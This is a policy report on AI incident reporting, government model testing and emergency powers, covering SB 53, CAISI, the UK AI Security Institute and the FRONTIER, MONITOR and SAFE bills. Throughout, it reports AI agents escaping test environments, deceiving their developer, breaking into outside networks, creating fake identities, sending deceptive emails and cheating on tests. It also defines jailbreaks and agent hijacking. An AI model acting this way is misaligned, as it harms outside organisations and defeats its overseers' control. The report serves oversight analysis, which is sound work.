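OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than any of these rules would have required. But early reports are incomplete. By the end of July the company had found that its models had affected more outside organisations than it first thought, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). It didn't give its full account until 26 August. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the incident. The EU code works this way, with updates at least every four weeks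 and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. California and New York allow a developer to amend its first report but don't require it.

California requires little information in an initial incident report. The state's portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, takes confidential submissions from developers and the public. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand the further details that, according to Arnold and Llerena, an official would want: how the company detected the incident and how long that took, whether it had seen earlier signs, how hard it was to regain control, and whether any harm continues.

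Voluntary inquiries have the same weakness. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood, investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, so they could not say who had known about the warning signs in May.

A report is also more useful if its recipient can warn others. The California Legislature let Cal OES share incident reports within government, but did not mention sharing them with companies at risk. If AI agents were attacking several firms through the same software flaw, those firms would need the warning most.

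### Protecting the reporter

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but a company must explain in its report why the incident qualifies. Under the deception clause, it must write that its own model deceived it and demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. Few lawyers would let a client write that in a doubtful case. If companies had to report only the facts, and officials decided whether the incident qualified, reporting would require less of an admission.

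If a company doesn't report an incident, an employee still might, but SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only safety staff. Legislators narrowed it late in the bill's passage (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer who maintains the test servers might be the first to see a model escape and still not be protected. In aviation, by contrast, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA as easily as pilots can.

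### Public databases and what they can measure

Researchers without official reports mostly rely on public databases, which draw heavily on the news and whose categories can mislead. On 31 July, the OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classed OpenAI's escaped agents as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", because its AI-generated analysis found no realised harm. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack ten days earlier.

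*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much can be learned from such data. It uses the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. When data are late and incomplete, health agencies often track an epidemic by assigning it to a phase, such as rare, rapidly expanding or endemic. The paper tries the same with AI incidents, after correcting for reporting delays, media attention and how widely people used the technology.

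Self-driving cars gave them something to check against. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and to file their total mileage every year. The database had 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. From 2019 on, its monthly counts barely tracked the official ones, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers assigned each month to a phase, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore:

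(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so news reports of self-driving incidents were almost useless for working out what the mandatory reports showed.

The researchers found that the adjusted risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. There was no official count to check this result against. They measured the spread of deepfake tools by how many users had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a crude proxy for how many fakes people make.

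Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should decide which phase a risk is in, using the statistics as one input. Their own demonstration is weak evidence for this, because they already knew the industry's history when they picked out the important shifts in self-driving from news reports alone. Their more useful point is that the number of collisions means little without the number of miles driven. Incident reports on AI agents need a similar denominator.

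Anthropic reported three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. If it found six in 600,000 runs next year, the count would double but the rate would roughly halve. California's incident reporting form has no field for the number of runs.

### How reporting fails

Developers may not report every incident, but officials can estimate how many are missing by comparing two lists, as epidemiologists do. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, and victims, testers and journalists independently find ten, four of which are also on the developers' list. The developers' list then seems to contain 40% of all incidents, so the total is about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50, and developers did not report about 30 of them. The true total is probably higher, because spectacular incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

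Too broad a definition would send officials too many trivial reports. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, according to Arnold and Llerena. If one in ten of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained an attempt and each needed its own report, officials would receive about 14,100 reports from one company's review. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 3,500 hours, or two analysts working full time for a year. If the number of reports rises while the share that leads to a question or an alert falls, the definition is probably too broad. Companies could instead file quarterly totals of failed attempts and report individually only when a model gets out.

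One event reported through separate channels can look like several. The AI Incident Database holds about 4.4 reports per incident, and 7.5 for self-driving cars, but its editors group reports of the same incident. Governments may find this harder. A single breach could produce filings in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. California and New York will publish only anonymised totals, so anyone adding them up could count the breach twice. A shared incident number would let the agencies remove duplicates before publishing.

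Finally, officials may leave reports unread. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) includes sorting incident information by urgency among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but sets no deadline, and it lets the agency decide whether to review reports from the public. A growing delay between receiving a report and first contacting the company would suggest a backlog. The state's annual summary might not reveal one, because it has to cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Publishing the number of reports received alongside the number reviewed would reveal any backlog.

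## Government capacity to test models

Incident reports and risk assessments give officials only the company's account. If a developer tells California that its new model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, the Office of Emergency Services can't test the model to check. Even an honest developer might be wrong if its testers gave up too early.

No single developer's reports cover every question. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asks whether foreign models contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control them) and how far Chinese developers trail American ones. IFP also reports that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better at hacking than earlier models, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that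 defends American infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to Mythos.

### What testing capacity consists of

A testing body needs specialists who can bring out a model's full abilities. A model's score depends partly on the software and tools around it, which let it run programs or retry a failed step. IFP notes that finding the best setup takes experimentation. Testers also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem or exploited a flaw in the test. IFP puts the cost of one such specialist at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, and expects senior researchers to need higher salaries than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. Recruiting can easily take a year if candidates need security clearances.

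Access to models before release is quicker to get, since a company and an agency can sign an agreement within weeks. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). They cover joint research and testing before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But a government can lose voluntary access just as quickly. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

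No developer will want an unreleased model on machines that thieves could reach, so an agency needs secure computers for testing. It can rent ordinary computing in days, but a secure facility may take many months to build and approve. The tests also use a lot of computing. In July the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP's proposed budget for CAISI sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million a year, which may be too little if the institute is right.

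Governments already have much of the classified knowledge they need to test models. Intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers work, and weapons laboratories know which steps in making a pathogen are hard. A testing body can get this knowledge by working with them, as IFP expects CAISI to do with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. In June the White House gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of assessing models' hacking abilities, a deadline that a civilian office starting from nothing could hardly have met.

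Agreed test methods are the slowest part of testing capacity to build, and they need regular replacement. IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into them. It also thinks the finished tests could run for many years before needing major updates, which looks optimistic. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy in two years.

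The UK AI Security Institute began testing in November 2023 and published its first analysis of trends in December 2025, after evaluating more than 30 models (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). So a government can start testing within months if companies cooperate, but it needs a couple of years to collect results it can compare over time.

### Three testing bodies

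CAISI, now officially named the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that it has completed more than 40 model evaluations, but this figure is only a rough guide because The Standing is an anonymous news tracker.

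CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A loan spread over two years raises the total for fiscal year 2026 to about $15 million. IFP estimates the centre would need $26 million to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

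IFP's figures also give a rough idea of how many people these budgets could pay for. Its $84 million includes $52 million for technical and policy teams:

$52,000,000 ÷ $350,000 ≈ 149 people

With one support worker for every six to ten other staff, the total is about 165 to 175 people. At the same ratio of staff to money, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 20. A group that small could test a few models well, but it would struggle to test several models launched in the same month across hacking, biology and chemistry.

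Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, close to that of IFP's full version of CAISI. In October the government announced a further £120 million ($161 million) for it and £100 million for a separate AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute has also recruited skilled staff despite paying less than private companies. But it can't compel a company to share a model, so a larger budget won't help if developers refuse.

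The European Commission, unlike the British institute, can demand access to a model, so a developer can't end a test by withdrawing its cooperation. The Commission's AI Office still needs specialists to use that access. In the autumn, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more documents, which won't reveal anything the companies themselves have missed.

### One evaluation and what came of it

The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights on 16 June 2026, so CAISI, a US government centre, didn't need the company's permission to test it. CAISI published a 21-page assessment on 17 July, 31 days after the release.

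CAISI measured the model's ability in several fields, including software and science. It also tested how well the model resisted two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

To compare models over time, CAISI combined their results on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1. For one that scores 400 points higher:

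10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91% of the tasks solved

A lead of 200 points would multiply the odds by about 3.2, raising an even chance to 76%. The scale allows comparisons between models that took different tests, though the result still depends on which tasks CAISI chose.

CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That put it about six months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But NIST (2026) cautions that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass even robust safeguards.

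Britain's AI Security Institute separately tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills and found that it and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Because the two governments ran their own tests and reached compatible answers, the finding is more credible than either result alone. It also helps people preparing public services judge how much time they have. If a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking skill in January, hospitals and banks may have only until the summer before attackers can download a model with similar abilities.

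CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's model is mainly useful for informing other decisions. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation, so officials choosing software could use such findings. The assessment couldn't delay the model, which thousands of people might already have downloaded, and CAISI has no power to make Z.ai change it.

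The British tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, which caused the incident described earlier, involved deeper access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute gave the models internet access and switched off key classifiers, the programs that block dangerous uses. An ordinary customer couldn't have done this. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to real people. The institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring for its own tests.

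Even with access this deep, testers cannot rule out dangerous abilities they did not find. Models may also behave differently during testing.

### The American arrangement at the end of 2026

The US government asks companies to submit their most capable models before release but doesn't require it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", using a classified test and threshold. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

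The order's text allows more warning than the 30 days before public release that press accounts often describe. If a company plans to give its model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But "up to" 30 days could also mean two days. An earlier version allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). CAISI took 31 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, so a month leaves little time to test a model, discuss the results with its developer and fix what the testers found.

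The order leaves out CAISI, although it has the security agencies consult NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and notes that the order provides no new money.

The order told agencies to work out the details in a voluntary framework with developers. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but would not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies at a meeting the next day could not copy or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports. People briefed on the framework told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does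 not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would review submitted models, which would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

The framework excludes open-weight models. This is the wrong exemption if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. Chinese developers might have refused to submit their models anyway, but American developers might have agreed.

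In September the White House added a second voluntary scheme, an accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

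On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for these steps. The internal team, the outside auditor and a timetable for technical safety controls are due by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its own deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, even if no one has examined a model. The auditor would also start a month before the standards it needs for the audit are due.

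| Arrangement | What companies offer | What the government can enforce | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Tests before and after release | Nothing; participation is voluntary | CAISI and the developer; CAISI has stopped publishing |
| June order and August framework | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nothing; participation is voluntary | Government reviewers, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
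| September accord | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Nothing; the accord creates no legal duty | A committee of the company's own board |

Trump called the accord morally binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding. The administration hasn't said how it will check whether companies comply, according to the Associated Press. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves questions unanswered.

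California's SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable. If a large developer wrote its accord commitments on catastrophic risk into the framework it publishes under the law, it would have to keep them or risk a fine.

The federal scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. The June order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the government has other powers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. A company that knows this may not feel free to refuse a test. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, told readers to expect a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, also objects to the secrecy. Bills in Congress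 would replace the voluntary arrangement with compulsory tests.

### Government testers, auditors and officials on site

A government can test models itself, leave the work to private auditors, or place its own staff inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would. Developers don't pay government testers, but under a voluntary scheme they control access to the models, so a tester who publishes an embarrassing result may not see the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly held models back from Britain, though it isn't clear whether this was the reason. Another possible explanation is the June order, under which developers and the US government jointly choose which partners get early access. In August, Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

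Testers also need independence from politicians. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that officials there might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but the centre has no permanent director, which makes it harder to resist pressure.

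Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, since the company they examine chooses and pays them. Under the accord, they report to independent board members instead of the managers who run the controls, which helps a little. The government would pay on-site staff, but after a year of sharing an office with a company's engineers, they might come to see its risks as the engineers do. Agencies could rotate these staff between companies, but would lose some of what the staff had learned.

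Staff on site would have the biggest advantage in speed, because they could examine a model during training and search logs without waiting for the company to send anything. An official with access to Anthropic's logs and instructions to look for escapes might have found the April intrusions about three months before the company did. An outside auditor under contract can also start quickly, while a government tester has to wait for each model to arrive. But hiring a private firm doesn't make a test safer. One such firm, Irregular, misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model got onto the internet and broke into another company's service. According to Nolan, Irregular described this as the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

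Secrecy affects what testers can know and what they can tell others. Government testers with security clearances can use classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. Private auditors usually can't, so they are better suited to checking whether a company's controls work than to judging whether a model could help build a weapon. Developers would probably worry most about on-site testers, who could see trade secrets unrelated to safety.

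None of the three automatically informs the public. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while it implemented the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the centre had already had to take down its announcement of the new testing agreements. The GLM-5.2 assessment still came out in July, so the pause evidently allowed a report on at least one Chinese model.

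A columnist at Semafor objects that governments don't approve medicines or test car safety in secret. Some secrecy is easier to defend in AI testing, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company would help attackers. But CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2's overall ability and resistance to attack in an unclassified report. It could do the same for American models and leave out the methods that an attacker could copy.

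## Turning reports into decisions

A test result or incident report changes what a company does only if an official reads it, judges it serious and has the legal power to respond. A government could collect good reports for years and still be unable to act on one within a week, even though supporters of visibility infrastructure want it partly so governments can act quickly later.

### The steps from a report to an order

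A report that ends in an order passes through eight steps:

1. An office receives the report and logs it.
2. Someone sorts it by urgency, which emergency services call triage.
3. Analysts work out what happened, how much worse it could get and what the developer has left out.
4. The office shares what it knows with agencies that can protect likely victims.
5. Officials decide whether the facts meet the condition for acting, known as the trigger.
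6. The case reaches someone with the legal power to intervene.
7. That person issues an order telling the company what to do or stop doing.
8. A court or another authority reviews the order, and officials lift it once the danger has passed.

Some of these steps can happen at the same time. Officials can warn a hospital about stolen passwords before they understand the whole incident, because an unnecessary warning does little harm. An order to withdraw a product needs better evidence. California's SB 53 provides for officials to receive and review reports and share them within government, but it doesn't let anyone order a developer to stop using or releasing a model.

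### One report in two offices

Suppose a developer files an incident report at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Over the weekend, agents running on its newest model left their test environment and used stolen passwords to enter the network of a company that operates water-treatment plants. The developer has shut down the agents it can find but can't rule out that others are still running on rented servers. It plans to release the model to the public at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

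The table follows this report through two imaginary offices. One can only receive reports. The other also has staff on call and a right to see the developer's logs. Its head may suspend a model's release and use for 30 days if the model has entered critical infrastructure without permission and the developer can't show, within 12 hours of the office's first call, that it has regained control. All the times are illustrative.

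| Hours after filing | Office that only receives reports | Office with a prepared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The portal sends an automatic receipt | An answer on the form alerts the duty officer |
| 1 | The report waits in a queue | The officer phones the developer, which starts the 12-hour clock |
| 3 | The report waits in a queue | The cybersecurity agency warns water companies |
| 6 | The report waits in a queue | Analysts find signs in the logs that some agents are still running |
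| 13 | The report waits in a queue | The developer can't show control, so the trigger is met |
| 24 | An employee opens the report and asks a lawyer whether it qualifies | After hearing the developer's objections, the head of the office suspends the model |
| 30 | Staff request the logs, which the developer need not provide | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 54 | Staff forward the report to a federal agency | Analysts check the developer's repairs |
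| 72 | The developer releases the model | The release remains on hold |

Even if an employee had opened the report within a minute, the first office couldn't have stopped Thursday's release. It could have warned the water companies on Monday, though, because a warning requires only staff on call and permission to share information. A legislature that doesn't want officials to have the power to block models could still provide both.

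Both timelines start when the developer files, and by then the attack may be well advanced. In the table, with preparation, the order comes a day after filing. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, so earlier detection could have saved more time than a faster response from the office.

### Fixing the condition in advance

A trigger is a rule that requires or allows an authority to act if reported information meets a condition fixed in advance. Triggers save time because legislators and companies have already argued about what evidence is enough, who decides and how far an order can go. When a report arrives, officials only have to establish whether the condition holds. The developer can also prepare, for example by keeping the logs it would need to show that it has regained control. An official who halts a popular product the day before its launch can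 point to a rule that predates the dispute.

The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 sets out in detail how an assessor's finding could lead to government action. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), an assessor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

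A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, so together the two orders could halt a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

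The bill makes the referral compulsory but leaves the suspension to the Secretary's judgement. That is a sensible division, because even an accurate trigger will produce many false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose an office receives 200 reports a year, of which two are real emergencies. Its trigger catches 90% of the emergencies and wrongly fires on 5% of the other reports:

0.9 × 2 = 1.8 real emergencies

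0.05 × 198 = 9.9 false alarms

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) ≈ 15%

About five in six alarms would be false. If each one automatically led to a phone call and a request for logs, the office would lose a few days of work a year. But if each one took a product off the market, companies would soon have good reason to demand the trigger's repeal.

The main weakness of triggers is that legislators have to set them before anyone knows what will matter. SB 53's injury condition for reporting a loss of control looked outdated within a year, after the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no injury condition. Any loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights, would count as a critical safety incident.

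Vague wording avoids the problem of outdated thresholds but brings back the arguments a trigger is supposed to settle. The July bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" and, much like SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above a set size. Under a literal reading, a model that could plausibly cause such a disaster in five years already presents a risk, so the Secretary could suspend it now. A company's lawyers would reply that "imminent" must mean more, and a judge might need weeks to decide.

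A better law would use precise triggers for the kinds of events that have already happened, such as a model entering an outside network, and a broader emergency power for events nobody has foreseen. Officials using the broader power would have to give fuller reasons, because the legislature would not have considered the case beforehand.

### The European Commission's first case

The European Commission has the legal powers that California's emergency office lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer, and require access to a model so that its own staff or outside experts can evaluate it. It can tell a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or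 €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in sales is €600 million, whereas California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation.

The Act also lets the scientific panel that advises the AI Office send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to, and the Act sets no deadline.

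The summer's agent incidents gave the Commission its first chance to use these powers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, quoted in Bot Mutiny. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

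By 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was preparing one into each company and could open them in December, though the decision might be delayed until January.

The Act's exemption for research is one difficulty. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has some leverage over the companies because their other models are on the European market, but a court may have to decide whether that is enough.

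The Commission's pace is not good evidence of how it would handle an emergency, because it is investigating past conduct and a large fine needs evidence that will survive an appeal. A dispute over the Act's scope would be much more damaging in an emergency. If an unreleased model were attacking European hospitals, its developer could argue that the Commission had no power over it, just when officials needed logs and access. European legislators could remove that argument now by stating that the research exemption ends when a model affects computers outside the developer's control.

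### Three bills that would let the government block a model

The US government has already restricted a model without a law written for the purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. This approach may let officials act quickly, but companies have little idea beforehand what would lead to such an order or how they could get it lifted.

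Three federal proposals, none of them law, would create a regular procedure. Representative Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who evaluates the models and what must happen before the government can act.

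| Bill | Who tests | Who decides | What leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government; in the July version, the Secretary of Commerce | A dangerous model; in the July version, a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each covered release | The developer's plan to release an advanced model |
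| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous, or an emergency |

The most important difference between FRONTIER and MONITOR is what happens if officials do nothing. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer could release its model unless the Secretary issued an order, so an overworked office would let a model capable of attacking the water company go on sale. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for government approval, so the same office would hold up harmless models. FRONTIER is closer to a system for keeping the government informed, with the power to block a release in an emergency, while MONITOR restricts every covered release from the start.

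The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for mandatory assessments would bind laboratories only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the federal testing centre, allowed. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors.

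SAFE takes that route by placing government staff inside the companies, where they would test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and a rule requiring approval only for release would not have applied to it. The July version of FRONTIER could also have applied to that model, since the Secretary's orders could cover development and internal use.

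FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private assessors, who may hesitate to report a client. The July bill gives them a reason to do so. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence of any assessor that had verified models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need such an assessor. A laboratory with no revenue would be exempt however much it spent. The Secretary could still suspend its model, but no assessor would have a duty to report problems with it.

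SAFE would also let officials act before a model reaches a dangerous level. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Officials would need frequent, reliable reports from inside the companies to enforce these substantive restrictions. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a separate "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, before most of the bill.

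Some form of emergency power has support in both parties. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favours a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Roll Call, 2026). If Congress gave that power to Homeland Security and sent incident reports to Commerce, officials would have to pass each urgent case between departments. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this by having one department receive the reports and issue the orders.

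A new emergency power can also weaken the government's existing ones. Under the July bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's orders. Companies would gain a predictable procedure and a right to a hearing, but officials could no longer use other laws on those grounds if the Secretary hesitated. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly argues that a draft Anthropic circulated among lawmakers in the autumn could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

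## How long it takes from law to working oversight

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would not apply until January 2029, 18 months later. Gaps like this are normal, and oversight usually starts working only some time after a law takes effect, once officials have received some reports and used them.

### Six stages

A reporting law typically goes through these stages:

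1. The legislature passes the law and the executive signs it.
2. An agency writes the rules or guidance that companies need in order to comply.
3. The duties take effect.
4. The first reports arrive.
5. Analysts study the reports and compare them.
6. An official uses a report in a decision.

An oversight system is working only once it reaches the sixth stage, when someone makes a decision based on the evidence. That decision might be to suspend a model, warn hospitals or change a government contract. Leaving a company alone also counts, if someone has read its evidence first.

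### The AI laws so far

| Stage | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Signed 29 September 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | Approved by mid-2026 | In force August 2024 |
| Rules or guidance | Duties set in the act | Duties set in the act; new office may add rules | Duties set in the act | Code of practice, 2025 |
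| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Months from enactment to first duties | 3 | 12 from signing, about 18 from passage | At least 6 | 12 |
| First analysis | Public summary due from January 2027 | 2027 at the earliest | 2027 at the earliest | Autumn 2026, of documents that two companies volunteered |
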